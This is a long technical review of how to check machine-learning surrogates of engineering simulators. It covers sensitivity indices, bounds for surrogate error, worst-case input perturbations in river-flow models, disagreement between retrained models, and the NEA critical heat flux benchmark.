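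The second and third rows show that the indices do not reveal the sign of an effect. If the true law were 3·x1 + x2, a surrogate that had learned 3·x1 − x2 would match its indices but get the direction of one effect wrong. Palar and colleagues likewise note that Sobol' indices rank inputs well but do not show the direction of their effects. Morris's μ* also ignores signs. The plain average of the elementary effects keeps the signs, and would give 3 and −1 for this surrogate.

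The indices also don't depend on the output's scale. The model 6·x1 − 2·x2 has the same indices as 3·x1 − x2, although all its effects are twice as large. Comparing the surrogate's total output variance with the original model's reveals this scale error, so Var(y) is worth reporting next to the indices. A sweep of each important input shows the sign and shape of its effect.

Shapley effects are a related measure, based on a rule from game theory for dividing a shared payoff fairly. They split each interaction equally among the inputs involved, so they add up to 1 when the inputs are independent. For y = x1·x2, each input gets 0.5, whereas the total Sobol' index is 1 for both. SHAP, which is widely used in machine learning, applies the same rule to a single prediction and, unlike Shapley effects, keeps the sign of each input's contribution. For 3·x1 − x2 at x1 = x2 = 1, with both inputs averaging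 0, it assigns +3 to x1 and −1 to x2. Under the true law the values would be +2 and 0.

### Comparing an emulator with its simulator

The most direct way to use the indices is to compare their values for the emulator and the simulator it copies. If they differ, the emulator has learned a different balance of input effects, even if its held-out error is low.

Corona Guevara and Hu (2026), in *Structured Neural Chaos*, made this comparison for a new type of neural surrogate on five test problems with 2 to 13 uncertain inputs. Their surrogate is a sum of separate parts for each input and each pair of inputs, so they could calculate the indices directly from its coefficients. They computed reference values by sampling the original equations, using 131,072 samples for the largest problem and 262,144 for the others. The surrogate's first-order indices differed from the reference by 0.08% to 1.1%,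 and its total indices by 0.06% to 0.7%. Computing the reference values for the largest problem, heat conduction with 13 inputs, took about five days. Training the surrogate took less than an hour, not counting the time to generate the 8,192 solutions it learned from.

They also deliberately oversimplified a surrogate that predicted the deflection of a beam whose stiffness varied randomly along its length, described by seven inputs. A strict rule for discarding small terms removed some that contributed to the variance, so the total variance came out too low and the index of the most important input too high. The ranking of the inputs did not change. Some terms in the normal version barely reduced its prediction error but were needed for accurate indices. Choosing a surrogate by prediction error alone could therefore discard parts of the model that matter for its response.

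All five problems took so little computation that they could be solved hundreds of thousands of times. Engineers need surrogates most when that many runs are impossible, and then they usually have to estimate the simulator's indices from the surrogate itself.

### How surrogate error gets into the index

An index calculated from a surrogate has two kinds of error. Sampling error comes from using a finite number of runs, N, and shrinks as N grows. Surrogate error is the difference between the surrogate's exact index and the simulator's, and running the surrogate more times does not reduce it. A million runs of 3·x1 − x2 would give a precise estimate of 0.9 for the index of x1, even though the correct value is 1.

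Aufiero and Janson showed that sensitivity indices computed from a surrogate can be misleading. They used Hymod, a small river-flow model with five uncertain parameters, and analysed a score for how well it matched observed flow. One of their surrogates had a mean squared error of about 7% of the output's variance, equivalent to an R² of 0.93. For one parameter, the usual method applied to this surrogate gave a very narrow confidence interval around a value roughly double the true index.

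Their remedy, floodgate, adapts an earlier method by Lu Zhang and Janson for measuring the importance of variables in regression. It uses the surrogate but corrects for its error with a modest number of simulator runs. For each input i it calculates two bounds on the simulator's total index:

upper bound = (error without x_i) / Var(y)

lower bound = (error without x_i − error of the surrogate) / Var(y)

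Both errors are mean squared errors against the simulator. The "error without x_i" is the error after averaging the surrogate's predictions over x_i, so that they depend only on the other inputs.

The upper bound holds because the numerator of the true total index is the smallest error that any predictor without x_i can achieve, so a predictor built from an imperfect surrogate has at least that much error. The lower bound holds because some of the surrogate's error also affects the predictor without x_i. Subtracting the surrogate's error removes that shared part, and what remains cannot exceed the true numerator.

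In the two-input example, the true law 2·x1 serves as the simulator, and the inputs are independent with variance 1. Averaging the surrogate 3·x1 − x2 over x1 leaves −x2, whose mean squared error against 2·x1 is 5. The surrogate's own error is 2, and Var(y) is 4. The bounds for x1 are therefore 1.25 and 0.75, and since no total index can exceed 1, the interval is 0.75 to 1. The same steps for x2 give an interval of 0 to 0.25. Both intervals contain the true values of 1 and 0. They also contain the learned model's own indices, 0.9 and 0.1, so the bounds alone would not be grounds for rejecting it. Before trimming, the gap between the bounds is 0.5, which is the share of the variance that the surrogate fails to predict, so a more accurate surrogate gives a narrower gap.

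In practice the bounds come from a finite sample of simulator runs, so floodgate widens them into a confidence interval. As the number of simulator runs grows, a 95% interval is guaranteed to contain the simulator's true index at least 95% of the time. This holds for any surrogate, however poor, if the outputs are not too extreme (their fourth moments are finite) and the runs used for the interval were not used in training. A poor surrogate makes the interval wide, whereas the usual method can give a narrow interval that misses the true index.

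Floodgate uses the same simulator runs for every input, so it needs about N runs rather than N(d+1). With 100 runs of Hymod and a surrogate whose error was about 1% of the variance, it put one parameter's index between 0.467 and 0.757. Direct sampling with the same number of runs gave 0.116 to 0.758. The guarantee is weaker in small samples. For one parameter, the intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time at the smaller sample sizes, though never less than 80%.

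Robbe and colleagues used a simpler safeguard in their fusion study. Their surrogate was a polynomial chaos expansion, a weighted sum of polynomials chosen so that each term contributes separately to the variance. An input's total index is the sum of the squared weights of the terms that contain it, divided by the sum of all the squared weights except the constant's. To allow for surrogate error, they widened the uncertainty in the weights until the spread of the surrogate's predictions matched its error on test runs, and calculated how much the indices varied as a result. They took the largest standard deviation of any index as a threshold and treated indices below it as unreliable.

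Under conditions like those planned for the ITER fusion reactor, the energy barrier that a single helium atom must overcome to move through tungsten was clearly the dominant input affecting how much helium stayed in the metal. The surrogate was much less accurate for a laboratory plasma device with 17 uncertain inputs, and it was trusted only to identify the most important ones.

The threshold is easy to apply, but it lacks a guarantee like floodgate's. It widens the weights of terms already in the expansion, so it may understate the error if the expansion lacks an important term. It also applies the same cut-off to every input, although some indices are more certain than others.

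### When the data come from experiments

When a model is fitted to measurements, there is no simulator to supply reference sensitivity indices. In *Information fusion and machine learning for sensitivity analysis using physics knowledge*, Kapusuzoglu and Mahadevan (2021) compared neural networks with Gaussian processes in this situation. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a range of uncertainty with each prediction. Their data came from 39 plastic parts, each 3D-printed at a different nozzle temperature and speed. The output was porosity, the share of empty space between the printed filaments.

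They built four versions of each type of model. They trained the first only on the experiments. The second added penalties for impossible results, such as negative porosity. They trained the third first on 1,310 runs of a physical model of the printing process, and the fourth combined the penalties with this earlier training. To estimate the uncertainty in the indices, they drew 100 samples from each Gaussian process and ran each network 100 times with randomly chosen units switched off.

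The 95% intervals for the first-order index of nozzle temperature, using all 39 parts, were:

| Version | Gaussian process | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments only | 0.19–0.33 | 0.30–0.32 |
| With penalties | 0.18–0.33 | 0.22–0.24 |
| Trained first on the physical model | 0.17–0.29 | 0.25–0.27 |
| Both | 0.20–0.32 | 0.22–0.25 |

The networks also predicted porosity better, with an average cross-validation error of 0.013 to 0.015, compared with 0.019 to 0.021. Kapusuzoglu and Mahadevan concluded that networks give more accurate and less uncertain indices.

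The networks' narrow intervals deserve less confidence than their width suggests. The basic network's interval overlaps none of the other three networks' intervals, so they cannot all contain the true value. Its interval also moved by much more than its width as the data grew, from 0.45–0.50 with 5 parts to 0.17–0.18 with 20 and 0.30–0.32 with 39. The intervals come from switching units off in one trained network, which does not show how much the index would change after training on other data. The Gaussian processes' intervals were on average about six times as wide, but they all overlapped, and three of the four contained every network's interval. On this evidence, they describe the uncertainty better.

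Speed mattered more than temperature in both types of model. The Gaussian processes gave first-order indices of about 0.65 for speed and 0.25 for temperature. With 39 parts, the ranking is more reliable than the values of the indices to two decimal places.

### Comparing with the ranking that physics predicts

Theory sometimes predicts which inputs should matter most, and under what conditions the ranking should change. Sound passing through a flat plate is a good example. Sound transmission loss measures, in decibels, how much the plate reduces the sound, and the properties that control it change with frequency:

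- At the lowest frequencies, the plate's bending stiffness controls the loss.
- Near the plate's first natural frequencies, resonance controls it.
- Above these, the plate acts like a limp sheet, and only its mass per unit area matters.
- Higher still, the sound wave and the plate's own bending wave travel along the surface at the same speed. This effect, called coincidence, lets much more sound through. Stiffness and mass set the frequency where it begins, and damping controls how deep the dip is.

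Cunha, Zine and colleagues (2022), in *On Machine Learning-Driven Surrogates for Sound Transmission Loss Simulations*, checked whether surrogates followed this pattern. They trained a separate random forest for each frequency, using 2,000 simulated plates with seven inputs: density, elastic modulus, Poisson's ratio (which relates sideways to lengthwise strain), damping, thickness, width and length. They scored each input by how much the trees' splits on it reduced the spread of the outputs. This score is a by-product of training the forest and approximates the total Sobol' index, rescaled so that the scores add up to 1.

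For a simulated infinite plate, which has no resonances, the scores agreed with theory. Mass dominated at low frequencies, and damping became more important at high ones. Near the coincidence dip, density mattered most and thickness hardly at all. The formulas suggest that this is because greater density makes the plate heavier and raises the frequency of the dip, both of which increase the loss just below it. Greater thickness also makes the plate heavier but lowers the frequency of the dip, so its two effects oppose each other.

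Cunha and colleagues then gave the forests two extra inputs calculated from the original seven: mass per unit area, m = density × thickness, and bending stiffness, D, which grows with the cube of the thickness. This made the theory's regions easier to distinguish in the scores. At the start of coincidence, stiffness now ranked first, ahead of damping. They attribute this to the range of designs, since the dip's position varies from plate to plate and affects the loss more than its depth does. For the simulations of finite plates that included the plate's vibrations, they also tried a third input, R, which combines stiffness, mass and plate size to represent resonance.

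| Simulation | Error with original inputs (dB) | With m and D | With m, D and R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite plate | 0.21 | 0.12 | – |
| Finite plate, approximate correction for size | 0.36 | 0.25 | – |
| Finite plate, sum of vibration modes | 3.38 | 3.24 | 2.67 |
| Finite plate, finite elements | 5.76 | 5.60 | 4.86 |
| Sum of vibration modes, averaged over frequency bands | 2.19 | 2.01 | 1.49 |
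| Finite elements, averaged over frequency bands | 2.23 | 2.09 | 1.63 |

The errors are root-mean-square values. Extra inputs improved every surrogate, and most of all the infinite-plate one, whose error nearly halved.

One of their checks needed almost no knowledge of acoustics. The plates' material had the same properties in every direction, and width and length both ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 metres. Swapping the two should make no difference, so their sensitivity scores should be equal, and they were. Theory usually gives only an expected ranking of the inputs, so symmetry allows a more exact check.

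The results for the finite plate with the approximate correction only partly matched theory. Stiffness should influence resonance, but the scores showed no effect from it in that region. Cunha and colleagues attribute this to the simulation, whose correction depends on the plate's dimensions and ignores stiffness there. The surrogate had reproduced the simulation accurately, so retraining it would not have helped.

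The evidence is weaker for the two most detailed simulations. Cunha and colleagues acknowledge that errors of 3 to 6 dB are large enough to distort the scores. They also suggest that an inaccurate surrogate may explain why the scores were spread almost evenly over the inputs at high frequencies. The extra inputs depend on the original ones, which makes the scores harder to interpret. The scores are also for random forests, while neural networks were the most accurate surrogates in the same study when they had enough data. An engineer who chose a neural network would have to calculate its indices separately.

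## Does the surrogate hold up when inputs or training are perturbed?

Sweeps and global indices describe how one trained surrogate responds to deliberate changes in its inputs. In use, the inputs also contain errors, and the same training procedure could easily have produced a different surrogate. A surrogate has input robustness if small input errors, random or worst-case, barely change its predictions. It has retraining robustness if its response to each input stays much the same after retraining with another random seed, architecture or subset of the data.

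### Random and worst-case errors

A random-error test repeatedly adds noise to the inputs, about as large as the measurement error, and records how much the predictions vary. It shows typical behaviour but can miss a rare, harmful combination of errors. The worst-case perturbation is the input change, within a small fixed limit, that most increases the model's error.

For small changes, gradients give a good approximation to it. Let J be the model's error and g_i the rate at which J rises with input i. If no input may move by more than ε, J rises most when every input moves by the full ε in its harmful direction:

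change in x_i = ε · sign(g_i)

rise in J ≈ ε · Σ |g_i|

This is the fast gradient sign method, which researchers first used to fool image classifiers. If the input changes have random signs instead, most of their contributions cancel. With n equally influential inputs, the typical effect is about √n times smaller than the worst case. One year of daily values for three weather variables makes 1,095 inputs, so the typical effect would be about 33 times smaller.

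An input perturbation test is informative only if the limit on perturbation size is physically sensible, because any useful model fails if its inputs change enough. The natural limit is the measurement uncertainty of each input. The tester also has to remove impossible values, such as negative rainfall.

### Why a robust model can be wrong

In the two-input example, the true law is y = 2·x1. All four models below correctly predict 0 at x1 = x2 = 0, and each input can move by up to ε from that point.

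| Model | Largest change in the prediction | Largest error against the true law at the new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2·x1 (the true law) | 2ε | 0 |
| x1 + x2 | 2ε | 2ε |
| 3·x1 − x2 | 4ε | 2ε |
| always 0 | 0 | 2ε |

The constant model is perfectly robust but useless. The model x1 + x2 is just as robust as the true law, although half of its response comes from an input that has no effect in the true law. Only the last column distinguishes the true law from the other three models.

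The relevant column depends on why the input changed. A sensor error leaves the physical system unchanged, so the prediction should stay near its old value. If the system itself changes, the prediction should change as much as the true output does.

A small change in input can cause a large change in the physical response, and a correct surrogate must reproduce that sensitivity. For example, a slender column with a slight initial bow a₀ bends under a compressive load P until its mid-height is a₀/(1 − P/P_cr) out of line, where P_cr is the load at which a perfectly straight column would buckle. A 1% error in P changes this bow by about 1% at half the buckling load, but by about 23% at 95% of it. A surrogate that smoothed out this rise would look more robust but be more dangerous. Similarly, a correct surrogate for a chaotic flow should let small perturbations grow.

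Roy, Chakraborty and Alam (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, tested a surrogate that takes the starting velocity profile of a simple one-dimensional viscous flow and predicts the profile at a later time. They searched for the most harmful bump to add to the starting profile, then measured the surrogate's error against a numerical solver's solution for the bumped profile. The error was 3.27% on clean inputs and 12.15% in the worst case. The bumps covered about 30% of the profile, and the largest were 30–60% as high as its typical peak, which is large for sensor errors. The result comes from a single training run.

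Roy and colleagues also summarise earlier attacks on heat-exchanger surrogates, in which changes to fewer than 1% of the inputs raised the error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%. Random changes of the same size almost never had a comparable effect, so the surrogates would have passed a test that used only random noise.

### River flow in 1,347 German catchments

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models* (2026) applied the worst-case test to two models that predict daily river flow. One was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries memory from one day to the next. The other was HBV, a process-based model that passes water through five conceptual stores: snow, meltwater, soil and two layers of groundwater.

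HBV has 14 parameters for each catchment (the area of land that drains to a river gauge) and was calibrated on records from 1970 to 1999. A single LSTM covered all the catchments. It was trained on data from 1981 to 2010 and used 16 learned numbers to distinguish each catchment from the others. Both models received daily precipitation, temperature and potential evapotranspiration (the water that would evaporate if the supply were unlimited). The test period was 2011–2020.

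The researchers based the perturbation limit, ε, on known errors in weather data. The precipitation records differ from rain-gauge readings by 1–2 mm a day on average, and the temperature records are off by about 0.6 °C. They set ε to 0.2, meaning 0.2 mm a day or 0.2 °C, which is well within the data's uncertainty on any one day. They also reset negative precipitation and evapotranspiration to zero. Random errors would mostly cancel over time, but worst-case errors can have the same sign for months, and 0.2 mm a day adds up to 73 mm in a year.

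The loss of accuracy was measured by the rise in mean squared error (MSE) and the fall in the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE). KGE combines the correlation, variability and average of the predicted flow into one score, which is 1 for a perfect prediction. The median KGE fell from 0.833 to 0.728 for the LSTM and from 0.681 to 0.517 for HBV, so the perturbed LSTM still had a higher median than the unperturbed HBV. MSE rose in every catchment for both models.

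HBV's larger loss of KGE might have been due to its lower initial scores, since catchments with low initial scores tended to lose more. The researchers therefore compared catchments with similar initial scores. The table gives the median loss of KGE in each group, with the median rise in MSE in brackets.

| Initial KGE | HBV | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.117 (0.140) | 0.075 (0.075) |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.130 (0.145) | 0.102 (0.074) |
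| 0.6–0.7 | 0.163 (0.137) | 0.126 (0.105) |
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.188 (0.128) | 0.097 (0.066) |
| 0–0.5 | 0.220 (0.097) | 0.115 (0.038) |
| All catchments | 0.156 (0.133) | 0.082 (0.075) |

The LSTM was the more robust model in every group, on both measures.

The researchers then raised ε from 0 to 0.5 in small steps. In most catchments, performance fell almost linearly. Each extra 0.1 of ε lowered the median catchment's KGE by about 0.05 for the LSTM and 0.08 for HBV. In one catchment they examined day by day, a straight line fitted the predicted flow against ε with a median R² above 0.99 for both models. One hundred random sign patterns in the same catchment also gave nearly straight lines. Over such a small range, few of the LSTM's units switched on or off, and HBV probably seldom crossed its thresholds. A stronger, multi-step attack on several catchments gave almost the same results. Neither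 model showed the widespread sudden failures known from image classifiers.

These scores compare the predictions with the observed flow, so they measure tolerance of faulty weather data but not whether the LSTM responds correctly to a real change in the weather. HBV conserves water, so extra rain has to run off, evaporate or stay in a store, whereas the LSTM need not account for all of it. The study leaves open whether the observed robustness is good or bad, because nobody knows how each catchment would really have responded. In physical tests reported in *HydroTuring* (2026), a different LSTM predicted less runoff when 120 mm of rain was added.

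The error of both models rose most in dry catchments. The rank correlation between dryness and the rise in MSE was 0.69 for the LSTM and 0.76 for HBV. In these catchments a little extra rain can be enough to start runoff, so some of this sensitivity may reflect real catchment behaviour. The study tested only one version of each model, so other LSTMs or process-based models might rank differently.

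### Searching a digital twin for jumps

A worst-case test needs a correct answer to measure error against, and a slow simulator can supply only a few. de Conto and colleagues reduce the number of simulator runs by searching the surrogate alone for neighbouring inputs with very different outputs:

1. Draw M random inputs over the whole range. Score each with a method that estimates how much the inputs contribute to one chosen output, and keep the N highest-scoring points.
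2. Draw M new points in a small region around each of these, score them again and keep the N highest.
3. At each point kept, find the two most influential inputs. Run the surrogate on an M × M grid of values for those two, with the other inputs fixed.
4. Return the neighbouring grid points whose outputs differ most.

The engineer can then run the physics model at only these pairs and add training data wherever the surrogate is wrong. The search is a heuristic, so it may miss the largest jump.

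De Conto and colleagues tried the search on a surrogate that predicts plastic strain (permanent deformation) from the visible displacement of a structure. They had 276 simulations, each taking about an hour, and the surrogate reached an R² of 0.8. They give aluminium under repeated loading as an example of why the search is needed, because its response is so nonlinear that a poorly spread set of simulations could miss the critical regions. They did not report results for an aluminium surrogate. They also did not report any physics runs at the pairs the search returned, so it is unconfirmed whether the surrogate departs from the physics in those suspect regions.

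The method assumes that most physical models are smooth, so it treats a jump in the surrogate's output as suspicious. But some real behaviour changes sharply, as when a metal starts to yield, and only a physics run can show whether a particular jump is real. The search also can't detect a surrogate that wrongly stays smooth across a real threshold, so it would find no fault even in one whose output is constant.

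### Overlaying the sweeps of retrained models

To check retraining robustness, an engineer trains perhaps 10 or 20 models with different seeds, architectures or data subsets, and keeps those whose held-out errors are close to the best. The engineer then runs the same sweep on each model from the same baseline and plots the curves together. The data and the training method determine the response where the curves lie close together, but where they diverge or slope in opposite directions, the problem is underspecified and no single curve is reliable.

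In the two-input example, the standard error calculated earlier for a fit to 100 noisy cases was 1. About 95% of the sweeps of x2 in such a fan would therefore have slopes between −2 and 2, centred on the true value of 0, and the models' held-out errors would hardly differ.

Retrained copies of a surrogate can have similar average error but differ widely in how often they fail. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) trained one surrogate with four seeds and tested each copy on the same 1,100 accident scenarios. The mean absolute error stayed between 0.0247 and 0.0270, but the number of failed scenarios ranged from 30 to 53. A scenario counted as failed if the prediction was worse than a constant equal to the scenario's own average. The copy with the most failures also had the highest median R².

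The seed can also determine whether the physics comes out right. In *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026), a run was healthy if the density at the centre of the simulated system kept rising until the simulation stopped. Three of five retrained copies of one design met this criterion, compared with none of the five copies of a second design. Training each design only once would have had a 40% chance of showing no difference.

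Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025), in *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, compared the partial dependence curves of similarly accurate models on 35 datasets. For each dataset, they used software to train up to about 20 models of various types and kept those with an RMSE within 5% of the best. They averaged the curves of these models, drew a 95% confidence interval around the average, and measured what share of the best model's curve lay inside it. The share was below 70% on 15 of the 29 datasets with a result. For concrete strength, 5 of 22 models qualified and the share was 69%.

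The most striking disagreement was in data on forest fires, where the best model's curve fell slightly as air temperature rose, while the average curve clearly rose. However, 21 of the 22 models were within 5% of the best, which suggests that none of them had learned much.

The interval describes the uncertainty of the curves' average, so it is a poor guide to their spread. It narrows as more models qualify, even if the individual curves stay as far apart. With only two models, it stretches from one curve to the other and so nearly always contains the best model's curve; coverage was between 96% and 100% on the five datasets with two qualifying models. The same caution applies to the band in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025), which comes from averaging a response curve over several refits on different training data. An engineer who will use one of the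 models needs to see the individual curves.

Architecture and training settings can also change a surrogate's sensitivity estimates. In *Ensembles of Neural Surrogates for Parametric Sensitivity in Ocean Modeling*, Sun, Egele and colleagues (2025) kept the ten best surrogates from a large automated search. These gave clearly different estimates of how the ocean state responds to a parameter representing the effect of small eddies.

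### When the retrained models agree

Combining retrained models is an old way to deal with the differences between them. In *Robust artificial neural network for reliability and sensitivity analyses*, Oparaji, Sheu and colleagues (2017) used a Bayesian method to average networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They then used the averaged model, with confidence intervals, to analyse a simulation of a British nuclear effluent treatment plant.

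Averaging models cannot remove an error they all share. In the two-input example, a training method that penalises large coefficients produces a model close to x1 + x2 every time. The sweeps from these models would nearly coincide, but all would have half the correct slope for x1.

Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, measured how far the spread between models understates real error. They trained ten copies of a river-flow LSTM on 269 catchments in western Canada, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. They divided the scatter of the actual errors by the spread between the copies. A ratio of 1 would mean the spread was the right size. The ratio was about 2 at low predicted flows and 4.3 in the highest tenth. On the 603 catchment-days when the river rose above its 1980–2005 maximum, it was about 18.

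The spread identified which predictions were likely to have the largest errors, but ranking the days by predicted flow alone worked almost as well. Part of the shortfall comes from errors in the measured flow, which the ratio also includes. These errors are probably greatest in extreme floods, when hydrologists must extrapolate the relation that converts water level into flow.

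## What have sweeps shown in models fitted to engineering tests?

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD, has collected sweeps from 48 surrogates trained on the same set of laboratory tests. There is less evidence from structural and geotechnical engineering, and most of it comes from small studies.

### Critical heat flux

Boiling water cools a hot surface very effectively until the heat load passes a limit called the critical heat flux, measured in kilowatts per square metre. Beyond it, steam blankets the surface or the liquid film on it dries out, and the cooling suddenly becomes much worse. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat regardless, so its temperature jumps and the fuel rod may fail. Designers therefore keep the heat load well below the critical heat flux, and overpredicting the limit is more dangerous than underpredicting it.

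Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing*, set out the NEA's exercise. The public data are 24,579 measurements that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission released, from 59 sources over 60 years. In each test, water flowed up a vertical tube with even heating along its length. Five inputs describe a test:

- the tube's diameter, D
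- its heated length, L
- the pressure, P
- the mass flux, G, which is the mass of water passing through each square metre of the tube's cross-section per second
- the outlet quality, X, which is the share of the flow that would be steam at the outlet if steam and water were in thermal equilibrium (it is negative if the water is still below its boiling point)

The organisers also held 560 blind points, from four other datasets, whose measured values the participants did not have.

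| Input | Public data | Blind data |
|---|---|---|
| D (mm) | 2–16 | 4.6–37.5 |
| L (m) | 0.05–20 | 0.61–8 |
| P (MPa) | 0.1–20 | 2–15 |
| G (kg/m²s) | 8–7,964 | 179–18,580 |
| X | −0.50 to 1.00 | −0.21 to 1.00 |

About 250 of the blind points lie outside the public range. In 219 of them the tube is wider than 16 mm, and in 34 the mass flux is above 8,000.

Finally, participants ran their models on ten "slices", each a sweep of one input through 15 evenly spaced values. Each input has two slices, at different baselines. The organisers chose baselines near real measurements and asked participants to compare each curve with those measurements and with the standard look-up table. The expected response therefore comes mostly from data rather than theory, and it isn't always smooth. In one slice, the critical heat flux drops sharply with rising quality at about X = 0.4.

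### Scores on public and blind data

The 2006 look-up table interpolates over pressure, mass flux and quality between values tabulated for an 8 mm tube, then multiplies the result by (D / 8 mm)^−0.5 to correct for diameter. It does not use heated length. Its mean absolute error on the public data is 19.8%. The organisers' example neural network has an error of 8.0% on the same data, but it was trained on most of them.

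*Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the 48 models, which came from 31 institutions and included 32 neural networks, 15 tree-based models and one Gaussian process. On the public data, the best models had errors three to five times lower than the table's. Participants could train on any of those points, so this figure partly measures how closely a model fits its training data. The blind points are a fairer test, and on these the lowest errors were two to three times lower than the table's within the public range, and up to two times lower for tubes wider than 16 mm.

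The organisers called these conclusions preliminary. The full report is due at the end of 2026, according to the OECD NEA's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* page.

### What the slices showed

Most models showed no obvious overfitting in the slices. Their responses to mass flux, quality and heated length mostly agreed wherever measurements existed, but their responses to diameter differed more. Where measurements were missing, the models disagreed widely, both inside and outside the range of the data, even when their scores were similar. This is another case of underspecification, seen here across models from dozens of independent teams.

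Some curves were completely flat in length, pressure or mass flux. Any model without length as an input, including the look-up table, must give a flat response to it. A flat response to pressure or mass flux is much harder to justify, since both are main inputs of the table. Le Corre and colleagues called these results strange and referred participants to the project's issue tracker. A faulty submission file could produce a flat line just as a faulty model could.

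The organisers judged the slices from plots, with no numerical pass mark, and did not say how many models behaved badly. Each slice also had only fifteen points across the full range, about 1.4 MPa apart in pressure or 570 kg/m²s apart in mass flux, so it could miss a narrow kink between points.

### Heated length

The organisers had warned participants about heated length before anyone submitted a model. An earlier study of the database had found that critical heat flux depended strongly on it. The organisers could see no physical justification for this in long tubes, where conditions at the outlet should largely determine when cooling fails. All the tubes in the database are fairly long, at least 50 diameters if the outlet quality is positive and at least 25 if it is negative. *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also notes the inverse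 correlation between heated length and critical heat flux in these data.

All but four of the 48 models used heated length anyway, as did the organisers' reference network. One team used heated surface area instead, but length can be calculated from area and diameter. In their results, the organisers described the link with length as a clear correlation "but no causation".

The heat balance of the tube shows how such a correlation can arise. All the heat that enters through the wall leaves with the water:

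q·π·D·L = G·(π·D²/4)·(X·h + s)

Here q is the heat flux, h is the heat that turns one kilogram of boiling water into steam, and s is the heat that brings one kilogram of the incoming water to its boiling point. Solving for q gives

q = G·D·(X·h + s) / (4·L)

Because h depends only on pressure, the five inputs fix everything on the right-hand side except s. The organisers removed the inlet temperature from the blind data because a model that also had it could calculate the answer exactly without learning anything about boiling. Even without it, a model can still do well by assuming a typical value of s.

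In one of the slices for length, the tube is 8 mm wide, the pressure is 9.8 MPa, the mass flux is 1,000 kg/m²s and the outlet quality is 0.587. At this pressure h is about 1,330 kJ/kg. If s is between 200 and 600 kJ/kg, the heat balance puts q between about 980 and 1,380 kW/m² in a tube 2 m long, and between about 330 and 460 kW/m² in a tube 6 m long. These ranges do not overlap, so knowing the length narrows the possible values of q a great deal, even if boiling at the outlet does not depend on length.

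Heated length is arguably worth keeping as an input because it reflects some of the flow's upstream history, which is known to affect when cooling fails. But it is only a crude proxy for that history, because two tests can match in all five inputs and still differ in their inlet conditions.

Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Critical Heat Flux Models*, measured how much accuracy improves when heated length is an input. They trained each type of network 20 times on the public tube data, with and without heated length. The mean error on held-out tubes was 8.84% with it and 13.77% without it, compared with 20.04% for the look-up table. Close to half of the network's gain over the table therefore depends on heated length.

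The 48 models broadly agree about length, but this does not show that the response is physical, because they were all trained on the same tubes and could have picked up the same correlation. Tubes with uneven heating would be a better test, because the flux at the point of failure then differs from the average flux in the heat balance. *Data Collection with Non-Uniform Axial Power* (2025) describes new data of this kind for the benchmark's second phase. The NEA has set the first submission deadline for that phase for September 2027.

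### A sweep of diameter at fixed length

The organisers published the reference network's full results for one slice, in which the diameter rises from 2 to 16 mm while the heated length stays at 6 m, the pressure at 14.7 MPa, the mass flux at 998.5 kg/m²s and the quality at 0.391. The last column below gives the largest heat flux that the heat balance allows if the water enters at 0 °C. At this pressure and inlet temperature, h is about 1,020 kJ/kg and s is about 1,580 kJ/kg.

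| Diameter (mm) | Look-up table (kW/m²) | Reference network (kW/m²) | Heat-balance limit (kW/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,258 | 658 | 165 |
| 5 | 796 | 305 | 410 |
| 8 | 629 | 450 | 660 |
| 11 | 537 | 377 | 910 |
| 15 | 459 | 484 | 1,240 |
| 16 | 445 | 439 | 1,320 |

The table's curve falls smoothly with an exponent of −0.5 because its diameter correction uses that exponent. The network's curve changes direction six times over the 15 points, and between 5 and 15 mm it rises overall, with an exponent of about +0.4. The network's average error is less than half the table's, but its curve is no use for choosing a tube diameter.

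At the narrow end, both models are given a case that has no physical answer. A 2 mm tube heated evenly over 6 m cannot absorb more than about 165 kW/m² and still have an outlet quality of 0.391, so no experiment could produce either prediction. The database has no tube of 3 mm or less that is longer than 0.68 m, so this end of the sweep is extrapolation even though each input is within its own range. Both diameter slices use a length of 6 m, which may be one reason the 48 models differed most on diameter.

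The heat balance may also explain part of the network's curve. With length, quality, mass flux and s held constant, the balance makes q proportional to diameter. Between 5 and 8 mm, the network's prediction rises roughly as diameter to the power 0.8, which is close to the balance's exponent of 1 and far from the table's −0.5. A network that had partly learned the heat balance would behave this way. Overfitting could also produce a rise over such a short range, and a single slice cannot separate the two explanations.

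### From tubes to rod bundles

A reactor's fuel rods stand in bundles, and water mixes sideways between the channels around them. For this reason, Furlong, Salko and colleagues (2026) left heated length and inlet conditions out of their model inputs in *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles*, an earlier study of eight bundle tests. They argued that these inputs greatly improve accuracy in isolated tubes but can reduce it where water crosses between channels. The gain in tubes is large. An earlier model that used inlet conditions had a mean error of 2.90% on 2,458 held-out tube tests.

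In the larger study, Furlong and colleagues tested this argument by running the tube-trained networks, without retraining, on 4,863 tests of square bundles, inside a program that simulates the flow around the rods. The mean error was 21.8% for the network that used heated length as an input, 25.9% for the one that did not, and 28.6% for the look-up table. Among the hybrid models, which learn a correction to an older formula, adding heated length lowered the error in one design and raised it in the other. In the 1,467 tests with uneven heating along the rods, where a spurious dependence on length should do the most harm, the two plain networks had almost identical median errors of 18.4%.

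The expected harm did not appear, but the test could easily have missed it. The errors include the flow program's own mistakes about local conditions. In one example, different settings for the mixing between channels changed the calculated safety margin by more than 45%. The comparison also measures only accuracy, so a network could predict more accurately on average with heated length as an input and still mislead a designer about the effect of changing it.

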